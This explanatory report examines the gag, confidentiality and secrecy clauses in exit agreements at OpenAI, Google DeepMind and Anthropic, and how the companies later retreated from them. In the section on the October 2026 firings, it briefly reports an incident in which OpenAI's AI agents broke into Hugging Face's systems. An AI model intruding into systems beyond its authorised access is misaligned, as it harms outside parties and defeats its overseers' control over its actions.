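# What former staff of frontier AI companies may say after leaving

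## What can stop a former employee from speaking?

People who leave the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, know things that few outsiders do, such as how a company tested a model, what the tests found and how managers answered objections. Contracts they signed on joining or leaving can limit how much of this they may repeat, and the promises in these contracts differ. One common promise is to keep the company's secrets. People often confuse this with another promise, which is not to criticise the company at all.

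In May 2024, OpenAI got into widely publicised trouble over a policy that made departing staff promise not to disparage the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned, The Information recounts. In the autumn of 2026, some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain protested against a contract clause that bars them from criticising Google for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

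### What a person signs, and when

Some terms of an employment contract may still bind a person after the job ends. The contract often includes or comes with a confidentiality agreement. *Long Farewell Securing Effective Release Agreements*, advice to employers from SHRM, an American association of human-resources managers, recommends that every new hire sign one, along with a document assigning to the company whatever she invents at work.

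Companies such as OpenAI also pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar units. An employee earns this equity over time, and the part she has earned is her vested equity. The grant agreements can attach conditions to leaving, and those conditions can indirectly restrict what she says afterward.

The last possible restriction is a separation agreement, also called a severance agreement in the US, which a company may offer when someone leaves. The British equivalent is a settlement agreement, which typically ends a dispute. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, explains the exchange in *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*. The departing employee gets money or benefits, often some weeks or months of salary. In return, she waives legal claims against the company and usually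 makes further promises about property, references and what she will say.

Under the rules the EEOC sets out, the company has to give the employee something of value that she is not already owed, which lawyers call consideration. Holiday pay she has already earned does not count. By the same logic, one would expect vested equity not to count either. OpenAI's *General Release* (2024) was unusual because it offered the departing employee only the equity she had already vested.

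A departing employee can refuse a separation agreement and forgo the payment, but may feel financial pressure to sign. The EEOC describes a woman who signed a waiver for ten weeks' severance pay and later argued that she had no real choice, since she was her grandchildren's guardian and the family's source of income. The court held that this was not duress. Her case concerned a waiver of discrimination claims, not a ban on criticism, but it suggests how much financial pressure a US court may tolerate before calling a signature involuntary.

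A former employee who refuses to sign a separation agreement is normally still bound by the confidentiality agreement she signed in her first week. SHRM advises employers to write separation agreements so that they preserve those earlier promises.

### The clauses

A **non-disparagement clause** is a promise not to criticise the company. *NLRB Attacks Broad Nondisparagement and Confidentiality Provisions in Employee Severance Agreements* (2023), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reproduces an ordinary example from a Michigan hospital's severance agreement. The laid-off staff promised not to make statements, to other employees or to the general public, that could "disparage or harm the image" of the hospital, its affiliates, or their officers, directors and employees. The clause has no end date and no exception for true statements, opinions or facts that anyone could look up.

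A **confidentiality clause**, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), is a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information, whether the speaker praises or criticizes the company. A former employee who publicly praises an unreleased model and cites its test scores breaks this promise, as does one who leaks an embarrassing memo.

Everyday language often blurs the difference between a ban on disclosure and a ban on criticism. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on workplace secrecy, uses "NDA" as shorthand for non-disclosure, non-derogatory and non-disparagement clauses. This suits a paper about harassment, where any of these clauses can silence a victim. It is confusing in the case of former AI staff, because a company can truthfully announce that it has dropped its ban on criticism while keeping every confidentiality clause in force.

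A **secrecy-of-terms clause** is a promise not to reveal what the agreement itself contains. The Michigan hospital's papers had one as well, with exceptions for a spouse, for legal and tax advisers, and for legal compulsion. *Using non-disclosure agreements*, by Acas, the public body that advises on employment disputes in Britain, describes a milder version, under which people must keep the details to themselves but can still say that they made an agreement. *What is a confidentiality clause or agreement?*, a Legal Choices guide for the British public, also mentions a harsher version, which forbids them to say that an agreement exists. A secrecy-of-terms clause hides the agreement's other clauses from outsiders. If a former employee says nothing about her old company, an outsider cannot tell whether she has no complaints or has promised not to voice them, and under the harsher version she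 is not allowed to say which.

Finally, a non-disparagement clause can be a **mutual clause**, under which neither side may make negative remarks about the other. Mondaq's *What Employers Should Know About Settlement Agreements Before Terminating an Employee* describes non-disparagement this way. A departing employee may want a mutual clause, for instance if she fears what the company will tell her next employer. It is also harder for the company to abandon, because releasing her from her obligation would not release the company from its own.

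### Why employers ask for them

Employers give mostly ordinary reasons for restricting what former staff say. In a 2019 consultation, the UK government accepted that confidentiality clauses can properly be used in employment contracts to protect trade secrets and in settlements to let both sides of a dispute make a "clean break". AI companies rely heavily on trade secrets. When OpenAI (2026) published its internal policy on raising concerns, it kept its ban on current and former employees revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make legally protected reports, and cited the technology's implications for US national security. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

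None of that explains a ban on criticism, which covers much more than secrets. The usual defence is that such bans are common. During the technology layoffs of early 2023, experts in Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023) called these terms "pretty standard" in severance agreements. One of them said companies want the agreements signed mainly so that employees can't sue. The other terms have a reasonable commercial logic too. A company may be unable to answer a former employee's story without discussing her performance or her colleagues, and it may not want the next person it lays off to know what the last one got.

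Fortune's experts were describing what is standard in severance agreements, though, where the person gets months of pay in return and can say no. A lifetime ban in the papers someone signs to start a job is a different bargain, and their remarks don't show that it is common. Acas advises employers not to use non-disclosure agreements routinely, and it counts clauses against critical comments as such agreements.

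### Three ways to back down

A company criticized for a non-disparagement clause can delete it from future contracts, release the people who have already signed, or promise not to enforce it. These steps affect a given person quite differently. In May 2024 OpenAI announced all three within a day. NBC Los Angeles carried a statement that the company would remove the clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", along with a memo promising not to enforce other such terms.

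Deleting a restriction from a company's standard contract helps only people who have not yet signed it. In early November 2026, Google said it had updated its terms for new hires so that the ban on disparagement no longer applies after they leave. IBTimes UK noted that existing contracts did not change.

A release is the company's agreement to free a former employee from a promise she has already made. (Lawyers also use the word for her waiver of claims against the company.) It is the best of the three for her, particularly in writing, because she can produce the document if the company later changes its mind. However, a release covers only what its wording says. It may not cover someone with a mutual clause, as in OpenAI's case, and a release from the ban on criticism does not end the duty of confidentiality.

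When a company promises not to enforce a clause, the clause stays in the contract. The former employee has to trust that the promise covers what she plans to say, and that the next general counsel or owner will keep it. A court might well hold the company to a promise she had relied on, but she would have to argue the point, probably at her own expense. A Google executive made that company's promise in an internal message to staff on 30 October 2026, so outsiders know of it through the press.

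A clause may also stop people from speaking without being enforced. In its 2023 ruling on the Michigan hospital, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces US labour law, held that merely offering severance on such broad terms was unlawful. The offer could deter people from exercising their rights, whether or not they signed and whether or not the employer tried to enforce the terms. WSGR points out that the ruling did not ban these clauses outright, and the rights in question belong mainly to non-supervisory staff acting together over working conditions. But the reasoning about deterrence also applies to former AI staff, since a cautious person may go by her contract, whatever a company spokesperson says.

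### Five things a former researcher might want to say

A hypothetical researcher signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined an AI company. When she left, she accepted three months' pay under a separation agreement with a non-disparagement clause and a secrecy-of-terms clause. She now wants to (a) say that the company rushed a launch, (b) describe an unpublished test result, (c) say that she signed an agreement, (d) report a danger to a regulator, and (e) criticise the company using only public documents.

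| What she wants to do | Non-disparagement clause | Confidentiality clause | Secrecy-of-terms clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Say a launch was rushed | Forbids it | Forbids any inside details | Does not apply |
| (b) Describe an unpublished test result | Applies if the result is unflattering | Forbids it | Does not apply |
| (c) Say that she signed an agreement | Applies only if she says it as a complaint | Unlikely to apply | Forbids it in the harsher version |
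| (d) Report a danger to a regulator | Cannot stop a protected disclosure | Cannot stop a protected disclosure | Cannot stop a protected disclosure |
| (e) Criticise from public documents | Forbids it | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Only the ban on criticism that she signed stops her from making statement (e). Any journalist or student could publish the same argument from the same documents, and it reveals no company secrets. Statement (a) involves both the ban on criticism and the confidentiality clause. "They rushed it" is an opinion, but people will naturally ask how she knows, and an honest answer (say, that the testing period shrank from six weeks to two) is probably confidential.

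Statement (d) depends more on law than on contract. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from retaliation or contractual penalty. In Britain, as IBTimes UK explains, a contract term is void so far as it tries to stop a worker from making one (Employment Rights Act 1996, section 43J). The worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and tends to show a listed failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. In the US, the EEOC says no agreement can stop someone from filing a discrimination charge with it or helping in its investigations. A researcher worried about a dangerous model would need broader protection than that, but the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, now contain whistleblower protections aimed at AI companies.

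A former employee's legal protection can depend on whom she tells. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", such as the California Attorney General's hotline, without notifying the company first. Its appendix for the European Union adds that the law there may protect public disclosure, for example to the media, only in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports did not lead to proper action in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The same warning may therefore be safe in a letter to a regulator but risky in an interview. Making a protected report also does not cancel the rest of her contract. Acas gives the example of a worker who raises concerns about her organisation's emissions data and then sells the data to a competitor. No agreement can prevent her from raising the concerns, but her employer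 can still take her to court for the sale.

Now suppose the company releases the researcher from the non-disparagement clause. She can publish (e) at once, and (a) as a bare opinion, but she still can't describe the test result in (b). Whether she can do (c), or even tell anyone about the release, depends on whether she is also released from the secrecy clause. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post written after OpenAI began sending out its releases, argues that when a secrecy clause covers the non-disparagement clause itself, outsiders can hardly be confident that someone is free to criticize the company unless she clearly says so.

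The public therefore knows about these contracts from scattered evidence of unequal strength. Some contracts have leaked, and others have been published by the people bound by them. OpenAI's exit letter and release from 2024 are online, and Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, posted the clause he had signed. Companies say what they have changed, and former employees describe what they signed. Court and arbitration records can reveal a clause when somebody sues. Watchdog groups also publish scorecards and assessments of company policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group, reviewed OpenAI's revised policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

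## What did OpenAI's exit papers demand, and who has been released?

Outsiders know a good deal about OpenAI's exit terms because former employees leaked them. In May 2024 the news site Vox published two articles on what the company asked departing staff to sign, and it included three versions of the papers with the second article. A 2024 exit letter and General Release, with the employee's name removed, are also available in full.

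### The papers

The letter acknowledges the employee's resignation and deals mostly with routine matters such as key cards and health insurance. In the middle of these, OpenAI told her that if she had any vested units, she was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The units were her stake in Aestas, the holding company for staff equity.

The General Release contained a promise not to sue, and it listed whistleblowing claims among those she gave up. It also dealt at length with what she could do and say afterwards. In paragraph 14 she agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI or a long list of people connected with it, including its officers, employees and equity holders. Defamatory statements are listed separately, so "disparaging" presumably covers true statements too. The ban was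 limited to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A private complaint to a friend might have been allowed, but a newspaper interview about poor safety testing probably would not have been.

The ban had no end date. The same paragraph forbade her to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and current or prospective employees. Read broadly, that could cover advising a friend not to take a job there.

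In paragraph 10 she promised to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if any of them talked. Vox's first article, excerpted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, reported that even acknowledging the agreement was a breach, but paragraph 10 expressly mentions only the terms and the amount. In practice this made little difference, because she could hardly explain her silence without revealing one of the terms.

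Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI proved that she had broken her promises, it could recover its legal fees and anything it had given her under the agreement, expressly including equity. She could therefore lose the equity if she refused to sign, or if she signed and later spoke. Both sides also agreed to take disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco, so a dispute over a former employee's remarks might never have reached a public court.

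The release made exceptions that let her file charges with government agencies, give them information and take part in their investigations. She also kept her rights under US labour law to act together with colleagues, and she could disclose information about sexual harassment unless she was the accused. But if a court or agency ordered her to speak, she had to notify OpenAI's human-resources department promptly in writing. A nervous person could easily have read these terms as a warning to stay away from regulators, even though the text allowed contact with them.

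### Seven days to sign

The letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign the release, but the release became void if they had not signed it within seven. Vox found the shorter deadline in two cases it reviewed. When one former employee asked for another week to go through the documents, a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". The representative added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

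Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California lawyer and one of four employment law experts Vox consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Staff at technology start-ups often get most of their expected pay as equity, and they tend to regard the vested part as already theirs, like last month's salary. Investors then valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, and one person's vested equity there could be worth millions of dollars.

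Most former employees gave in, according to Vox. One declined to sign and hired a lawyer. The company then switched from warning that it could cancel his units to telling him that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises. A person shut out of every tender offer would still own the units but might have no way to sell them.

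Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used this tactic or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. This reply covers people who join competitors, but not those who refused to sign or who signed and then criticised the company.

### The man who refused

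Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, mainly on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the Berlin whistleblowing group AIWI, describes what happened next. He did not mention the exit papers at first. In an online comment on 11 May, he confirmed that he had refused to sign them and said the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

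He explained that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He added that he was still "not completely free to speak" because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

Several former employees besides Kokotajlo report in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that they never signed the exit papers, and at least one had left before any equity vested. A blogger's claim, quoted by AIWI, that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed is therefore too strong. Kokotajlo was unusual because he had a great deal to lose, refused to sign and then talked about it. People who had signed could not safely describe the terms, but he had never promised to keep them secret.

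Vox published its first article on 17 May. Its reporter, Kelsey Piper, later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours.

### What did Sam Altman know?

The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He added that the provision should never have been in the documents, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019. He said the team had caught it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

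Vox's second article, on 22 May, made these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed the exit letter that threatened the equity. The release named Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, as the company's signatory. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the equity holding company on 10 April 2023, a date that also stands on the title page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). According to Vox, the papers he signed allowed the company to

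- cancel the vested equity of anyone who left and did not sign a general release within 60 days,
- reduce to zero, at its sole discretion, the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and
- decide who could take part in tender offers.

Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read every clause, since chief executives sign long documents that lawyers have drafted. The clause on leaving, as Vox describes it, required a "general release", and someone who read only that clause would not learn that the release contained a lifetime ban on criticism. Altman's claim that nobody had lost vested equity may be true, since Vox documented threats but its articles don't describe a cancellation.

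But Altman's apology was about the power to cancel equity, which was in the papers he signed. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge. The company did not directly answer, although Kwon apologized for the distress it had caused. Gizmodo said the documents suggested that Altman did know. They show that he approved the power to take vested equity. Nobody outside the company has established whether he knew that his staff were using that power to get signatures on a ban on criticism.

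### The message of May 2024

OpenAI announced its retreat on 22 May and wrote to former employees the next day. It acknowledged that they might have been told to sign a release with a non-disparagement provision to keep their vested units. "Regardless of whether you executed the agreement", the company wrote, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units" (quoted in Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024).

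This covered both people who had signed and people who had refused. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* noted that it was unclear whether someone who had given up equity by refusing would get it back. According to OpenAI's wording, it had not cancelled any equity, so it had none to return. Kokotajlo should therefore have kept his units. But OpenAI did not promise that he or anyone else could sell them, and Vox urged the company to promise that too.

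In his apology, Altman promised only to leave former employees' equity alone. OpenAI later went further and released most people who had signed the standard papers from the ban on criticism.

OpenAI did not release former employees whose non-disparagement clauses were mutual. The clause in the standard General Release applied only to the employee, so a mutual clause suggests that someone negotiated it. Senior people with good lawyers are the most likely to have done so, and they may also know the most. OpenAI has not said how many such agreements exist.

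OpenAI's promise not to enforce any other non-disparagement terms also covered non-solicitation clauses, which typically bar people from recruiting former colleagues or approaching customers. It is unclear whether the promise covers mutual non-disparagement clauses. If it does, OpenAI promised not to enforce clauses from which it had declined to release people.

The duty of confidentiality remained, and the General Release defined confidential information broadly enough to include staffing, policies and "contract provisions". The announcements didn't mention the promise to keep the terms secret, though some former employees have since described the agreement in public.

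### Did everyone get it?

Sceptics noticed at once that the wording might not cover everyone. Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. The company told Vox that it was contacting people who had signed "a standard exit agreement", which might leave out anyone who had negotiated a change. Outsiders also had no good way to check, because a former employee who never received the message might still feel bound to secrecy and so be unable to complain.

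Some commentators also doubted that the message was legally binding, since OpenAI had received nothing in exchange for it. This worry about the release is probably overdone, because California law governs the agreement, and section 1541 of the state's Civil Code makes a written release valid without any new payment. A lawyer for OpenAI could still point to paragraph 19, which required both sides to sign any amendment. But it would be awkward for the company to sue someone over a promise from which it had publicly released her.

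AIWI counts five people who have publicly confirmed that they received a release. The canaries post estimates that more than 500 may have signed the agreements, which would mean about one in a hundred has confirmed a release. Others may have been released without saying so, because most people who leave a company have no wish to criticise it and no reason to announce that they can. For an ordinary former employee who signed the standard papers, OpenAI's public statement is fairly strong evidence that she is free to criticise the company. The statement doesn't cover someone with a mutual clause, and someone with individually negotiated terms would need to see a release of her own.

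### The letter and the complaint

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the message, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, organised it, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge. Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI. Six of the eleven withheld their names, including all four who still worked there.

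The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, set up anonymous reporting channels, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. OpenAI had already conceded most of the first demand. The last went much further because it would have loosened the duty of confidentiality, which the company had not changed. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave OpenAI credit for the change on disparagement but wrote that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", in a post quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, but its statement did not accept the four demands.

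Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo's charge that the company was "recklessly racing to be the first there". He had kept his freedom to give that opinion, but many of the internal facts behind it are likely to be confidential.

In July, whistleblowers from OpenAI took the contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. Federal rules forbid companies to use agreements that impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. In a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, Luskin (2024) called OpenAI's agreements illegal and asked the SEC to investigate. One whistleblower told the Washington Post that the contracts discouraged "talking to federal regulators", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make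 protected disclosures.

Both sides could cite the General Release. It allowed an employee to contact agencies, but it also made her give up any money she might recover if an agency pursued certain claims on her behalf, and it required her to tell OpenAI about official orders to speak. The complaint also covered other documents. Senator Chuck Grassley, who obtained the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC's chairman, wrote to Altman that the letter raised concerns about OpenAI's employment, severance, non-disparagement and nondisclosure agreements.

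OpenAI's withdrawal of the terms in May did not necessarily protect it from an SEC penalty. In its first case of this kind, in 2015, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording and contact people who had signed. No comparable action against OpenAI has become public, and AIWI found no disclosed outcome. This could mean that the SEC took no action, reached a private conclusion or is still looking into it.

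The visible consequences were political. Five senators wrote to Altman in July 2024 asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any provisions that could penalise employees for raising concerns. Senator Grassley followed in August with questions about possible SEC investigations and how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities. In May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would make restrictive NDAs unenforceable against good-faith reports of AI dangers and let whistleblowers take claims to open court instead of arbitration. AIWI described the bill as still moving through Congress.

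### The Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI also published its internal rules for reporting problems, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), in October 2024. The first public version is marked "v.10.2024". AIWI's case study gives the date as October 2024 in one place and April 2024 in another, but April was when OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line, a hotline for anonymous reports, according to the company's post about the policy. OpenAI also says it had the policy internally long before publishing it, so staff may have known the rules before the public did.

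In the 2024 text, OpenAI promised not to retaliate against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern turned out to be unfounded. It also said that it did not prohibit people from reporting to government agencies or giving them documents. This statement came after the SEC complaint and addressed its central charge, but OpenAI has not said that the complaint prompted it.

The expanded version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* of 12 January 2026, has a separate category for AI safety concerns, alongside ordinary misconduct. This matters because a model can be dangerous without anyone breaking a law. OpenAI's NDAs still bar former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures.

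AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy among the frontier AI companies, but its case study also lists weaknesses. OpenAI's protection against retaliation may be a voluntary commitment that employees cannot enforce, and it is unclear how independent complaint handlers are from the legal department, human resources and senior executives.

### Critics since 2024

Former employees have repeatedly criticised OpenAI under their own names. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control future AI systems, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. William Saunders, a former member of that team, testified to the US Senate in September 2024 that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced systems safe. Carroll Wainwright said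 that his faith in OpenAI's non-profit structure had "significantly waned".

Former employees were still criticizing OpenAI by name in October 2026. A blog post by thezvi on that month's dismissals, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes two of them. Pamela Mishkin called the firings an effort to undermine the commitments AI companies had made on outside evaluation. Girish Sastry accused OpenAI of giving "vague explanations" and waiting for people to forget. Paragraph 14 was written to prevent statements like these. Mishkin and Sastry may be free to speak because OpenAI released them or because they never signed, and an outsider often can't tell which.

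### The firings of October 2026

The three people dismissed were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All worked on AI safety or on making models act as people intend, and all had publicly voiced concern while employed. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Their case follows from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate from its offices for six days. Korbak was their main technical contact. Balesni also worked on the investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report.

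On 8 October the three gave their account on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety had told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said he got no details and nothing in writing, and that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in the post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

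Balesni's account was similar. He wrote that in his exit call the company complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a joint letter in which they said they had talked to outside groups in coordination with board members and top executives, and denied being the source of a news story about OpenAI's less monitorable new models.

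OpenAI disputes this. It told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, and it called the matter a significant breach of trust. In a memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep working with outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor models and maintain open dialogue with other safety researchers.

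The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The researchers have given specific accounts, but they are describing their own conduct. OpenAI has confirmed that it dismissed them over sensitive information but hasn't said what the information was or who received it, possibly for legal reasons or to protect other employees' privacy. In an earlier, similar case, OpenAI reportedly fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He has since said that this was a pretext for punishing him after he took security concerns to the board.

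In either case, the dispute is about confidentiality obligations, which OpenAI kept in 2024. A current employee may be free to criticise the company but can still lose her job over what she told an outside evaluator. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside evaluators, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

KJZZ's account mentions no severance offer or exit agreement for any of them. Within about a week of losing their jobs, they were describing their exit conversations and accusing OpenAI of inventing its reasons, so it seems unlikely that they had accepted a ban on criticism. They might have turned one down, as Kokotajlo did, received papers without such a clause, as OpenAI promised in May 2024, or received no papers at all. Whether they kept their equity is a separate question, because the 2023 incorporation papers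 let the company cancel the vested equity of people it dismissed. OpenAI has since promised never to take vested equity away.

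## What did Anthropic's agreements say, and what has it withdrawn?

No exit papers have leaked from Anthropic. Most of what outsiders know about its contracts comes from an argument on an internet forum in mid-2024, a few weeks after OpenAI dropped its own ban on criticism.

Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum where many AI safety researchers write, was the first to raise the issue. He said he was confident that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Put more plainly, he said, the company had offered at least one person a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about it or tell anyone about the promise. He based this on private information that he couldn't share. He knew of nothing like OpenAI's threat to vested equity, but he thought the effect on public debate was similarly bad.

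Habryka's claim rested on weak evidence, an unnamed source and an unseen contract, and the first attempts to check it were inconclusive. An Anthropic employee had read their own contract carefully and found no such clause. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI's staff hadn't seen their clause either until they were leaving. A former employee who left Anthropic in mid-2023 said the company had never offered him such an agreement. These accounts are compatible with Habryka's claim if Anthropic offered the agreements only to some departing staff.

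### The co-founder's reply

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, then replied in public and conceded a good deal of it.

He first wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, and that nobody had risked losing any by criticising the company. He was describing past practice rather than conceding anything, and his account was consistent with Habryka's information. Anthropic did offer departing staff money to sign, but it was money they had not yet earned. Those who refused lost the offer and kept everything they already had.

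McCandlish then admitted that Anthropic had by default put standard non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements, and also into some employment contracts outside the United States. He called these "narrow cases", but didn't name the countries or say how many people had signed. Habryka objected that a default term in every severance agreement sounded like the opposite of narrow. Other readers answered that companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss or lay off. Habryka then asked whether Anthropic had also offered it to people who resigned, and apparently got no answer. The employment contracts got little attention in the argument, although they are arguably worse, because a new hire normally gets no separate payment for accepting the clause.

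McCandlish said that since 1 June Anthropic had been going through its standard agreements and removing the terms, because their routine use conflicted with its mission. The change helps only people who sign later. If the date is right, Anthropic began revising its agreements about two weeks after the news about OpenAI broke and before Habryka made any accusation against it.

McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic was free to say so. This release covered everyone at once, without their having to ask, but it lifted only part of the secrecy-of-terms clause, because he didn't mention the agreement's wording or the payment.

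He offered less on criticism itself. He said that if people who had signed wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic, the company would welcome the feedback and would not enforce the agreement. This promise covered only safety, so it did not protect a former employee who wanted to complain about how Anthropic treated its staff. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one of these agreements, asked whether the company would therefore enforce the clause on everything except safety. He found this surprising, because a company that thought it wrong to ask future employees for such an agreement should want to release past ones too.

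McCandlish didn't settle Nanda's question in his follow-up. He repeated that everyone could now talk about having signed, and added that Anthropic would continue to honour its own non-disparagement and nondisclosure obligations, for example under mutual agreements. If a former employee with a mutual clause criticises the company over safety, Anthropic may therefore still be unable to criticise her in return. OpenAI's exception for mutual clauses, by contrast, left the former employee bound.

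He invited anyone worried about an agreement to email the human resources department. OpenAI had written to its former staff, whereas Anthropic's former employees had to hear about the offer and then ask. Some may have hesitated because asking would have made it fairly clear that they were thinking of criticising the company.

### The clause Neel Nanda published

Nanda worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022. He signed a separation agreement in return for a cash payment and had no equity at stake. He doesn't think he is the person Habryka had in mind. If he is right, at least two people received such agreements. After the argument began, he asked Anthropic to release him, and it freed him from the ban on criticism and the secrecy clause. He still had to ask, which suggests that the company's review of its standard paperwork, by then some weeks old, had not helped people who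 had already signed.

Nanda then published the main wording. In the non-disparagement clause, each side promised not to make or publish "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, or about its directors, officers or employees. A true statement could therefore break the promise if it was disparaging. OpenAI's standard release banned only statements reasonably calculated to harm its reputation, and Nanda's clause had no such limit. However, Nanda's clause also bound Anthropic, while OpenAI's standard papers did not bind OpenAI in return.

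The clause exempted protected disclosures under Britain's Employment Rights Act, reports of crimes to law enforcement, reports of regulatory breaches to a regulator, and participation in any investigation that followed. It also protected the farewell letter he had written to Anthropic's staff. He could therefore have gone to the police about a crime, but he could not ordinarily have written a blog post arguing that Anthropic was making the race between AI companies worse.

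The secrecy clause was of the harsher kind, requiring both sides to keep confidential the agreement's terms, its existence and "the circumstances leading up to the termination" of his engagement. It barred him from telling outsiders why he left, which is the first thing they want to know when a safety researcher leaves an AI company. He had asked for and received two exceptions, but has chosen not to publish them.

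Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement to Nanda and negotiate changes for him. It recommended one but was willing to pay for another of his choice. Nanda thought this was unusual and gave the company credit for it. It may be less unusual in Britain, where employees generally need independent advice to validly sign away statutory employment claims in a settlement, and employers often pay for that advice. The agreement calls Nanda a consultant, so that rule may not have applied to him.

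Nanda had no equity to lose, and with the lawyer's help he changed some terms, but he didn't challenge the secret ban on criticism. He later wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and hadn't seriously considered declining to sign. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's papers, although he had much more to lose and didn't yet know what he would want to say.

Once he was free to speak, he said he was broadly a fan of Anthropic, had recommended that friends take safety jobs there, and would seriously consider going back. His main criticism was that the company seemed too willing to push AI capabilities forward and had not explained clearly in public why its policies had shifted. Someone deciding whether to work there would want to hear this kind of mixed assessment, but for about two years he risked breaching his contract if he gave it.

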